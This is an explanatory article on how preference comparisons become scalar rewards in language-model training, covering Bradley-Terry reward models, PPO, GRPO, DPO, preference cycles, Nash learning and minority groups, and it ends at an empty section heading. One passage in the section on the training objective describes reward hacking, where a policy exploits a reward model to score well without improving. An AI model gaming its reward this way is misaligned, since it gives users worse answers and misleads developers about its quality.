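# Scalar rewards, transformed rewards and asymmetric penalties in preference-based training of language models

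## How do human comparisons become a score that trains a model?

Preference-based training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to continue text and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers collect judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then adjust the model to write more of the kind that the judges pick. When people do the judging, this is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but other AI models can do it too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, traces the standard recipe to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. It breaks the recipe into three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model to the feedback, and optimise the policy (the language model in training) against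 the reward model.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the scalar reward. Later training receives no other information about what the judges wanted. A response that is accurate, curt, badly formatted and slightly risky still gets a single score, such as 1.3. How that score is produced and how training uses it determine whether it carries enough information, and what happens when developers transform it before training.

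### Comparing instead of grading

Developers mostly avoid asking raters to score responses directly, because people often find it unclear how to put a number on the quality of a response, as Casper and colleagues explain. Grading also takes more mental effort than comparing, and grades vary more from one rater to the next and shift with the order in which the examples appear. Another reason to use comparisons, which Lambert stresses in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

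Rating forms often let people record how much better one response is than the other. Some scales run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. But developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before they train the reward model, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

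Comparisons record which response a rater prefers but not by how much, so they favour responses with a high median value over responses with a high average. Casper and colleagues give an example. Responses of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Responses of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth nothing. Over many comparisons, A wins 60% of the time, although the rater's own estimates of B average 4.

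### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model's loss

In this example, a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and the model gives one of three kinds of response. Half the time it gives a good answer, with the right limit and a warning. A quarter of the time it refuses, and a quarter of the time it gives a harmful answer, confidently stating a figure that is far too high. These shares describe π0, the policy before preference training. A real model has vastly more possible responses, but three are enough for the arithmetic.

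To turn choices among such responses into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Equivalently, each response has a positive strength e^r, and its probability of winning is proportional to that strength.

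If the good answer scores 1, the refusal 0 and the harmful answer −1, raters should pick the good answer over the refusal 73% of the time, the refusal over the harmful answer 73% of the time, and the good answer over the harmful one 88% of the time. Under the model, the two 73% figures determine the 88%.

Nobody writes such scores down by hand. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then train the result on the record of choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

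loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which Lambert derives by maximum likelihood: minimising it makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model currently scores the good answer at 1 and the refusal at 0, and the rater chose the good answer. The reward model gave that choice a probability of 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the rater chosen the refusal, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training widens the gap after the first outcome and narrows it after the second, and the size of the push equals the probability that the reward model had put on the choice the rater did not make: 0.27 in one case, 0.73 in the other. The pushes balance out exactly when 73% of raters choose the good answer, which is how a pile of yes-or-no choices comes to fix a graded difference.

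It determines the difference only if we assume that disagreement is noise around one underlying score. Raters often disagree. The studies that Casper and colleagues collect report agreement rates of 63% to 77%, either among raters or between raters and researchers.

### The missing zero

The loss depends on differences between scores and on nothing else. Add any amount C(x) to all the scores for one prompt, and it drops out:

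σ((r1 + C(x)) − (r2 + C(x))) = σ(r1 − r2)

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the choices those scores predict. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 predict exactly the same choices as 101, 100 and 99. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the amount can also differ from prompt to prompt, so no number of comparisons can determine it. Where a trained reward model's scores fall on the scale therefore depends on its starting weights and on whatever the network happens to carry over from one prompt to another.

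So a score of 3 does not mean a response is good, a score of −3 does not mean it is bad, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 1 on another. Comparisons also don't show whether both responses were bad. A rater who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous doses leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong. Letting raters mark a tie does not solve this, since two tied responses can both be bad or both be good.

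Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so a developer who wants a zero has to choose one, for instance by picking a response that is good enough and subtracting its score from every score. Putting the refusal at 0 in the paracetamol case was such a choice.

### The objective and its optimum

Once the reward model exists, the developer turns to the policy. The usual goal, for each prompt, is to make this quantity as large as possible:

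expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

Here π is the policy in training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that π0 rarely gave. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

Developers accept this tradeoff because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, which themselves only approximate what is good for the user. If training optimizes the reward model's score hard enough, the policy finds responses that score well without being any better, which is called reward hacking. Casper and colleagues report that without the KL penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsensical text. They also cite a proof that, under mild conditions, reward hacking should be expected by default.

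The objective has an exact solution. Write u for whatever number the training uses as its reward, whether the raw score r or some function of it. The best policy is

π_opt(y) = π0(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(y) · exp(u(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert gives the full derivation, which is short. Divide the objective by β and gather everything into one logarithm. The result is log Z minus the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side above. The policy has no influence on log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best thing to do is to make them coincide.

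For the paracetamol prompt with β = 1, the good answer's 50% is multiplied by e (about 2.72), the refusal's 25% by 1, and the harmful answer's 25% by 0.37. The results are 1.359, 0.25 and 0.092, which add up to 1.701. Dividing each by the sum gives 79.9% good answers, 14.7% refusals and 5.4% harmful answers.

The best policy still gives a dangerous dose one time in twenty because moving further from π0 would increase the penalty more than the reward. A policy that always gave the good answer would have an expected reward of 1 and a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, for a net of 0.31. The mixture above has an expected reward of 0.74 and a penalty of 0.21, for a net of 0.53. Halving β to 0.5 cuts the harmful share to 0.9%. But no positive β can completely eliminate a response that π0 sometimes gives, or produce one that π0 never gives.

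### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

For a real model nobody can compute this optimum directly, because Z runs over every possible text. Training works towards it by trial. The policy generates responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, such as the average, and the remainder is the response's advantage. It then changes the policy's weights:

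change in weights ∝ advantage × (direction that makes the response more likely)

A positive advantage makes the sampled response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Methods that use this rule are called policy-gradient methods.

In the example, the average score under π0 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25. The good answer therefore has an advantage of +0.75, the refusal −0.25 and the harmful answer −1.25. If the three shares are modelled as a simple softmax (exponentials of three adjustable numbers, scaled to add up to one), one averaged step of size 1 moves them from 50, 25 and 25% to about 63.5, 20.5 and 16%. The refusal's share falls, even though refusing is harmless, because it scored below average. If the policy had started with 10% good answers, 20% refusals and 70% harmful ones, the average would have been −0.6, and the same refusal would have had an advantage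 of +0.6. The sign of an advantage therefore depends on how a response's score compares with the policy's current average, not on the score alone.

Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged if the baseline depends only on the prompt. Subtracting it reduces noise. With scores of 101, 100 and 99 and no baseline, each update would strongly raise the probability of whichever response was sampled, including the harmful one, and only the average over very many samples would favour the good one.

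Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF, learns its baseline with a second network, the value model. This network predicts the remaining reward at each token, so different parts of a response can receive different advantages. PPO also takes several steps on each batch of samples. To limit how far these steps change the model, it tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token that should become more likely, or falls below 1 − ε for one that should become less likely, that token stops contributing to the updates until the next batch. If ε is 0.2 and the whole response is treated as a single token, the good answer's probability could rise from 50% to about 60% before the updates stopped increasing it. PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token.

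Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. A group of eight with four good answers (reward +1), two refusals (0) and two harmful answers (−1) has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83, which gives advantages of +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

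The standardisation can strongly reward a harmful answer for being slightly less bad than the others in its group. If four harmful answers score −1, −1, −1 and −0.8, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, almost twice what the good answer earned in the mixed group. Even a reward with a meaningful zero would lose it here, because the group mean takes its place. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose responses score nearly alike. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division, but the prompts that would lose this extra weight include hard ones on which only one or two samples succeed, and those successes are worth learning from.

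### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, dates to May 2023, dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling. It runs the formula for the optimum backwards. If π_opt is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must have been

u(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z

Put this into the Bradley-Terry model and the term with Z, being the same for both responses, cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy's own probabilities:

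loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π0(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π0(rejected)))

The policy is thus also a reward model, with β log(π(y)/π0(y)) as its implicit reward. At the optimum worked out above, with β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.47, −0.53 and −1.53. These are the original scores of 1, 0 and −1, each lowered by 0.53, so the implicit rewards keep the differences between the scores but not their zero point.

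In practice, DPO differs from PPO and GRPO mainly in its data. Basic DPO learns from a fixed collection of response pairs, often written by earlier or different models, while PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the policy as it changes. Lambert reads the comparative studies as putting the sampling methods slightly ahead, but notes that developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run. DPO also has no separate reward score, so anyone who wants to alter the reward has to change the loss instead.

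### Which changes to a reward are real

The formula for the optimum also sorts alterations of the reward into those that do something and those that do not. Here is the paracetamol prompt again, with the best policy for several sets of scores:

| Scores (good, refusal, harmful) | β | Good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 79.9% | 14.7% | 5.4% |
| 11, 10, 9 | 1 | 79.9% | 14.7% | 5.4% |
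| 2, 0, −2 | 1 | 92.9% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 92.9% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 1, 0, −3 | 1 | 83.8% | 15.4% | 0.8% |

Adding 10 to every score multiplies every numerator by the same factor, which Z then divides out. This holds for any amount C(x), so the part of the score that comparisons leave undetermined does no harm as long as nobody transforms the score. Doubling the scores is the same as halving β, since only u/β appears in the formula. (Under GRPO even that much disappears: the standard deviation doubles along with the rewards, the advantages stay as they were, and the separate KL term does not notice.)

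In the first four rows, the gap between the good answer and the refusal equals the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer. Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number or changing β cannot alter the ratio of those gaps. The last row changes the ratio to one to three by moving only the harmful answer, from −1 to −3, and the old scores could not have produced the new best policy at any β. Any change beyond adding a constant per prompt and multiplying all scores by the same positive number is a real change to the objective in this sense, even if the ranking of the responses stays the same.

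Non-linear changes make the missing zero a practical problem because their effect depends on C(x), as Wang and colleagues warn. For example, if every score is capped at 0, scores of 1, 0 and −1 become 0, 0 and −1, and the policy still learns to avoid the harmful answer. Scores of 101, 100 and 99 fit the raters' choices equally well, but they all become 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

All of this assumes a KL penalty, and Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason have switched it off. With β at zero, the ideal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so changing the rewards doesn't change the ideal policy as long as the responses keep the same ranking. Such a change still alters the advantages, and therefore what the policy has learned by the time training stops.

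The literature often calls such changes "reward shaping", a term that used to have a narrower meaning. In classical reinforcement learning, shaping meant adding to the reward to speed up learning while preserving the best policy. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites the 1999 work of Ng, Harada and Russell on these invariant transformations. When a whole response counts as a single action, the addition comes down to the same amount for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change the best policy. In work on language models, the term covers any change to the reward, including changes that developers make because they want a different final policy.

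## Can a single score represent what people prefer?

Bradley-Terry training assumes that raters' choices depend on a single score for each response. This can go wrong in two ways. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so no ordering of the three responses fits. Or an ordering may fit the pooled choices but describe some raters badly because they want different things. Critics of scalar rewards often make both points at once, but cycles and disagreement call for different evidence and remedies.

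### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose a model can answer the paracetamol question in three safe ways. A short answer gives the daily limit and stops. A detailed answer adds warnings about alcohol and liver disease. A referral tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Three raters rank them:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: in a hurry | short | detailed | referral |
| 2: distrusts a bare number | detailed | referral | short |
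| 3: trusts pharmacists, dislikes long answers | referral | short | detailed |

Each rater has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer the short answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the referral, and two prefer the referral to the short answer. No three scores can match all these majority preferences, because they form a cycle and each response would have to score higher than itself. Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same score because each wins half of its comparisons. Equal scores predict an even split on every pair, but the raters split two to one.

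Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward captures the majority's preferences if, whenever more than half of the raters prefer one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no cycle. When there is no cycle, some response beats all the others, and a reward can be built by giving that response the top score, setting it aside, and repeating with the rest. Since the definition requires only the right order, a cycle rules out every scalar reward, including those that don't come from the Bradley-Terry model.

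With three responses there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six produce a cycle. A small case is easy to count by hand. If three raters each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 combinations are cycles, or 5.6%. More responses mean more triples that can go wrong. For n responses and at least three raters, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

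1 − c1 · e^(−c2·n)

where c1 and c2 are positive constants, so it approaches certainty as n grows. Liu and colleagues prove this under two assumptions about where rankings come from. Under "impartial culture", every rater picks a ranking uniformly at random. Under the Luce model, each response has a positive weight λ, and a rater fills in the ranking from the top, each time picking among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as n grows, and the constants then depend on those bounds and on the number of raters.

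They conclude that training on a reward will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it requires only one cycle among all the responses, and 100 responses contain 161,700 triples that could form one. More seriously, under the Luce model the probability that a rater ranks one response above another is λ1/(λ1 + λ2), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with r = log λ. (Impartial culture is the case of equal weights.) A scalar reward therefore represents this population's pairwise preferences exactly. The cycles appear because the theorem concerns majority votes within a fixed panel, and a small panel often votes against the population's preference when a pair is close. Cycles like the paracetamol one, where lasting groups hold conflicting rankings, would persist in a panel of any size, but how common they are has to be measured.

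### Cycles in real judgements

There is little data on cycles in human raters' preferences. A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle, and the real-world evidence that Liu and colleagues cite is a study from 2001. AI judges are easier to test because they can compare every pair cheaply.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took sets of three models, had a judge compare their responses to the same prompts in both orders, and averaged the two verdicts. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, cycles appeared on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% regardless of the models. Random verdicts would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge did little better than chance, and Xu and colleagues suspect that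 it couldn't tell the responses apart. When they pooled GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, no cycle remained among 20 models. Both judges are now old. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help little. *ELSPR* (2025), which presents a method for removing inconsistent judgements from training data, reports that trials of six prompt templates had brought only limited improvement.

A single score can also fail to represent preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose raters choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. The order A, B, C fits every majority, but under Bradley-Terry the first two figures imply that A should beat C 94% of the time. The best-fitting scores give 64%, 64% and 76%, which preserves the order but misstates the strengths of the preferences. This matters because policy training responds to the gaps between scores.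 *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) precisely distinguishes a cycle from a cyclic component. In this example, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C, and −0.41 for C over A. They would add up to zero if scores fitted exactly, but they add up to 2.37, so the preferences have a cyclic component even though they contain no cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this kind of inconsistency in seven open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings. For every model and task, the inconsistencies were too large to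 be explained by random noise around a single ranking, even with wording and presentation order held fixed. Some inconsistencies were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which the model draws one of several orderings at random and uses it to choose. The mixture often predicted the choices better than a single ordering did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers. Chawla and colleagues interpret the orderings as distinct systems of value, absorbed from many authors and annotators. That probably isn't true of all of them, since OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 orderings for questions about city populations, which have right answers.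 Some of the orderings may just be different ways of guessing.

### Scoring pairs with vectors

A judge that reads two responses together can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles. A developer can turn its judgments into rewards by sampling several responses, comparing every pair, and rewarding each response by the share of comparisons it wins. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 28 pairs for 8 responses to 2,016 for 64, and it doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset its position bias.

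Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a cheaper design, the general preference model. It reads each response once, as a reward model does, but returns a vector. In the simplest version each response gets two coordinates, (a, b), and the score of a pair is

s(y1 over y2) = a1·b2 − b1·a2, with P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(s)

Swapping the responses flips the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities add up to one. If b is 1 for every response, s is a1 − a2 and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If the vectors all have length one, s is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If the short answer is at 0°, the detailed one at 120° and the referral at 240°, then each beats the next, and the referral beats the short answer, with s = 0.87, or 70% of the time. The model also multiplies s by a scale factor computed from the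 prompt, and a factor of 0.8 lowers the 70% to the two-thirds in the example. With enough pairs of coordinates, the design can represent any preferences.

The flexibility has a cost. In two dimensions a response beats whatever lies in the next half-turn of the circle and loses to the rest, so no fourth answer can beat all three members of the cycle, however good it is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that extra dimensions only postpone the problem: for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score back in:

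s(y1 over y2) = r1 − r2 + (cyclic term)

Because the cyclic term has a limited size, a large enough r always wins. Both teams trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on standard benchmarks, with these accuracies for the best setting of each:

| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | not tested by Zhang and colleagues |
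| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | not tested by Zhang and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The large gain in the first row shrinks to 1.3 points with the bigger model and disappears on the harder benchmark. The hybrid's 0.85-point lead at 8B is also small, given that removing parts of the hybrid sometimes raised its score by up to 0.58 points. The plain scalar also had the best mathematics result at 8B.

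Even the vector model's 7.4-point advantage at 2B is little evidence about cycles. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and a scalar can in principle get every such isolated pair right. The vector model must have been easier to train for some reason other than its ability to represent cycles. To test cycles directly, Zhang and colleagues had to construct them from a dataset that rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The vector model predicted all of these comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry got 50 to 63% right. A ranking can get at most two of a cycle's three comparisons right, so this result confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often the ability to represent cycles matters.

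### Training towards an equilibrium

When preferences run in a circle there is no best response, but there can still be a policy that no other policy beats. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, looks for it. Define the chance that policy π beats policy π′ as the average preference when each writes one response to the same prompt. Then solve

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

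The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. In the paracetamol example, a policy that always gives the short answer loses two-thirds of the time to one that always refers. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its contests against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more than half.

Training reaches for this point through self-play. Let W(y) be the average chance that response y beats a fresh sample from the current policy. One round changes the policy to

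new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · W(y))

where η sets the size of the step. Start from 50% short answers, 25% detailed ones and 25% referrals. The values of W are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.54, and with η = 5 the shares move to about 49.5, 20 and 30.5%. Referrals gain because they beat the short answers that are currently common. Once referrals are common, detailed answers will gain in turn, and the shares keep circling. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. The proofs do not cover the last policy, which is the kind that their experiments evaluate.

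The update still uses a single number, W(y), for each response. Unlike a reward model's score, W(y) depends on the policy's current outputs, so the same response can have a high value in one round and a low value in the next.

Liu and colleagues analyse Nash learning as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. The equilibrium always gives the response that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and otherwise mixes at least three responses. When the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, Nash learning and reward training end at the same response. Liu and colleagues say the mixing protects minority views, and it does in the paracetamol example, where each rater gets their favourite a third of the time. But if 60% of raters share a favourite, the equilibrium always gives that response, and the other 40% never get theirs.

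Results with trained policies are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B by self-play against both kinds of preference model and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the policies' responses with its own. The policies trained on the vector model had higher win rates in all 12 comparisons. They also wrote longer responses, which AI judges tend to favour, and after the benchmark's correction for length their win rates were lower in 10 of the 12. In the most extreme case, the vector-trained policy's responses were 65% longer than the other policy's. Its raw win rate was 41.5%, compared with 38.6% for the other policy, but its corrected win rate was 39.0%, compared with 40.4%.

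Huang and colleagues do find a gain after correcting for length. Gemma 2 9B had a win rate of 52.2% when trained with their hybrid and 48.8% when trained with a Bradley-Terry model. The hybrid run also changed the weight of the cyclic term from round to round, so the two runs differed in more than the form of the preference model.

### What one score does to disagreement

Cycles need a particular clash of rankings, while ordinary disagreement turns up in any group of raters. When raters belong to groups with different preferences, a reward model without information about the rater learns the average:

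P(y1 preferred to y2) = sum over groups of (group's share of the ratings) × (group's own chance of preferring y1)

Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer the short paracetamol answer to the detailed one, with a score difference of 1 in its favour. The other 20% have liver disease and strongly prefer the warnings, with a difference of 3 the other way. The majority picks the short answer 73% of the time and the minority 5% of the time, which averages to 59%. The fitted score puts the short answer 0.38 ahead. If the minority's difference rises from 3 to 8, they almost never pick the short answer, but the average falls only to 58% and the short answer still leads by 0.34. Averaging the score differences instead would put the detailed answer ahead by 0.8. A rater can do no more than pick the same answer every time, so once a rater almost always does, a stronger preference barely changes the data.

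(Whether one should average the differences is another matter. In a Bradley-Terry model, a large difference means that a rater chooses consistently, and someone may choose very consistently about a thing they barely care about.)

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn the problem into what they call an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as what it loses, judged by its own reward and after the KL penalty, when it gets the policy trained on everyone's pooled ratings instead of one trained for it alone. For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, they prove that

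gap ≥ constant × ε · (1 − group's share) / β²

Here ε measures how much further the group's preferences are from another group's than anyone else's are. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. But it compares one shared policy with a separate policy for each group. If two groups want opposite responses to the same prompt, any shared policy will disappoint at least one of them, however its makers represented the preferences.

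The proposed remedy uses several scalar rewards instead of one. The algorithm starts with one reward model per group of raters. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats these two steps. It then trains the policy in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and taking a PPO step on that group's reward.

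In a first experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive reviews that ignored the wish for brevity, while the MaxMin policy managed both. For a larger test Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 playing two groups of users who wanted different styles of answer. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data, and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices and how often the trained policy beat the original model by each group's standards:

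| Training data | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Policy win rate, majority | Policy win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1, one reward | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1, one reward | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1, one reward | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1, one reward | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, and training on it produces a policy the minority likes less than the original. The MaxMin policy learned from evenly divided users, so the appropriate comparison is with the first row, over which it gains 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other. The win rates come from 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for two points.

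### The Borda count inside Bradley-Terry

Pooling does not always favour the majority. Liu and colleagues give an example with five raters and three responses. Two raters rank them A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, but Bradley-Terry training gives A the highest score.

Training stops changing the scores when the number of wins they predict for each response equals the number it actually had. If raters compare every pair equally often, a response with more wins therefore gets a higher score. Out of ten comparisons each, A won seven, C won six and B won two. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for A, 1.24 for C and 0 for B. They predict that A beats C 58% of the time, although 60% of the raters preferred C.

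Ranking options by their total wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count, and it is equivalent to ranking them by average position. Liu and colleagues regard the failure to choose C as a defect, but one could equally defend it. Nash learning would always give C, even though two of the five raters rank C last and nobody ranks A below second.

A less defensible feature of the Borda count is that the order of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer happened to include. If the developer removes B, which no rater puts first, only the comparison between A and C remains, and C wins it. If some pairs come up more often than others, that also affects the fitted scores.

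### The case for one number

The classic defence of a single number comes from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, which give each possible outcome with some probability. A policy is a lottery in this sense, because it gives each response to a prompt with some probability. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
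- Transitivity: someone who prefers L to M and M to N prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the first mixture better than the second.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of one number, their utility. The conditions determine this number except that it can be multiplied by a positive factor and have a constant added. The same changes can be made to a reward when β can be rescaled to match. So if a person cares about accuracy, tone and safety, and their trade-offs are coherent, a single utility can represent all three concerns.

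The theorem guarantees that such a utility exists, but rating forms don't reveal it. If the good answer has a utility of 1 and the refusal 0, the utility of the harmful answer depends on how much risk of it a person would accept for a chance at the good answer instead of a certain refusal. For someone who would accept up to a 50% risk, the harmful answer has a utility of −1. For someone who would accept at most 3%, it is about −30. The usual forms can't distinguish these two people, because they only ask people to compare responses, and both people rank the three responses in the same order.

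A group can violate the conditions even if every member meets them. The three paracetamol raters violate transitivity, and concern for the worst-off group violates independence. Suppose one response is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, and another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Always giving the same response leaves one group at 0, while alternating between the two gives each group 0.5 on average. But if each response has a fixed score, and leaving the KL penalty aside, a mixture can never score higher than the better of the two responses. So no fixed scalar can express the MaxMin goal, and the algorithm has to keep switching between rewards.

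The scalar form can also be defended empirically, because it reduces accuracy less than noise in the ratings does. If every rater picks the more popular response with the same probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The agreement rates of 63 to 77% that Casper and colleagues collected then correspond to a q between 75 and 87%. No reward model could predict individual choices better than that, so noise lowers accuracy by 13 to 25 points. A scalar score ranks the responses, and a ranking must get one comparison wrong in every cyclic triple. If 4 to 8.5% of triples are cycles, as Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo, this lowers accuracy by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The estimate is rough, since it compares noise in human ratings with cycles in an AI judge's preferences, but it is consistent with the near-tie between scalar and vector models at 8B.

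The case for a single score holds much better for cycles than for disagreement between people, because the calculation behind it treats every minority choice as a mistake. In the Tulu experiment, the minority's choices followed a pattern that a separate reward model could learn. The algorithm sorted users by which model best predicted their choices, and after four rounds every user was in the right group.

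## Does one number per response tell the model enough?

Even when raters agree and their preferences contain no cycles, a score that ranks every response correctly can give the policy little to learn from. Suppose the model answers the paracetamol question in 1,000 tokens. It explains what the drug does, lists some brand names, states a daily limit that is far too high, and closes with sound advice about alcohol. The reward model scores the whole response at −1. If the other responses in the group scored higher, GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage, so the update makes both the wrong limit and the sound advice less likely. Credit assignment is the task of working out which parts of a response led to its score.

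Policy-gradient training isolates the choices that affected the score by averaging over many responses. Suppose a response consists of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, each made by tossing a fair coin, and only one of them, the choice of limit, decides whether the score is +1 or −1. If each choice has its own adjustable number that sets its odds, every response pushes the number for the limit by 0.5 in the right direction and each of the other 999 by 0.5 in a random direction. After 100 responses, the average push on an irrelevant choice has shrunk to about 0.05, but the combined size of all 999 (the square root of the sum of squares) is still about 1.6, three times the useful push. The two become equal only after about 1,000 responses.

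So the update is right on average but noisy. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) accordingly argues that training needs only the total reward of each response, even to model what individual tokens contribute. This is true in the toy case, given enough samples.

### How many bits a verdict carries

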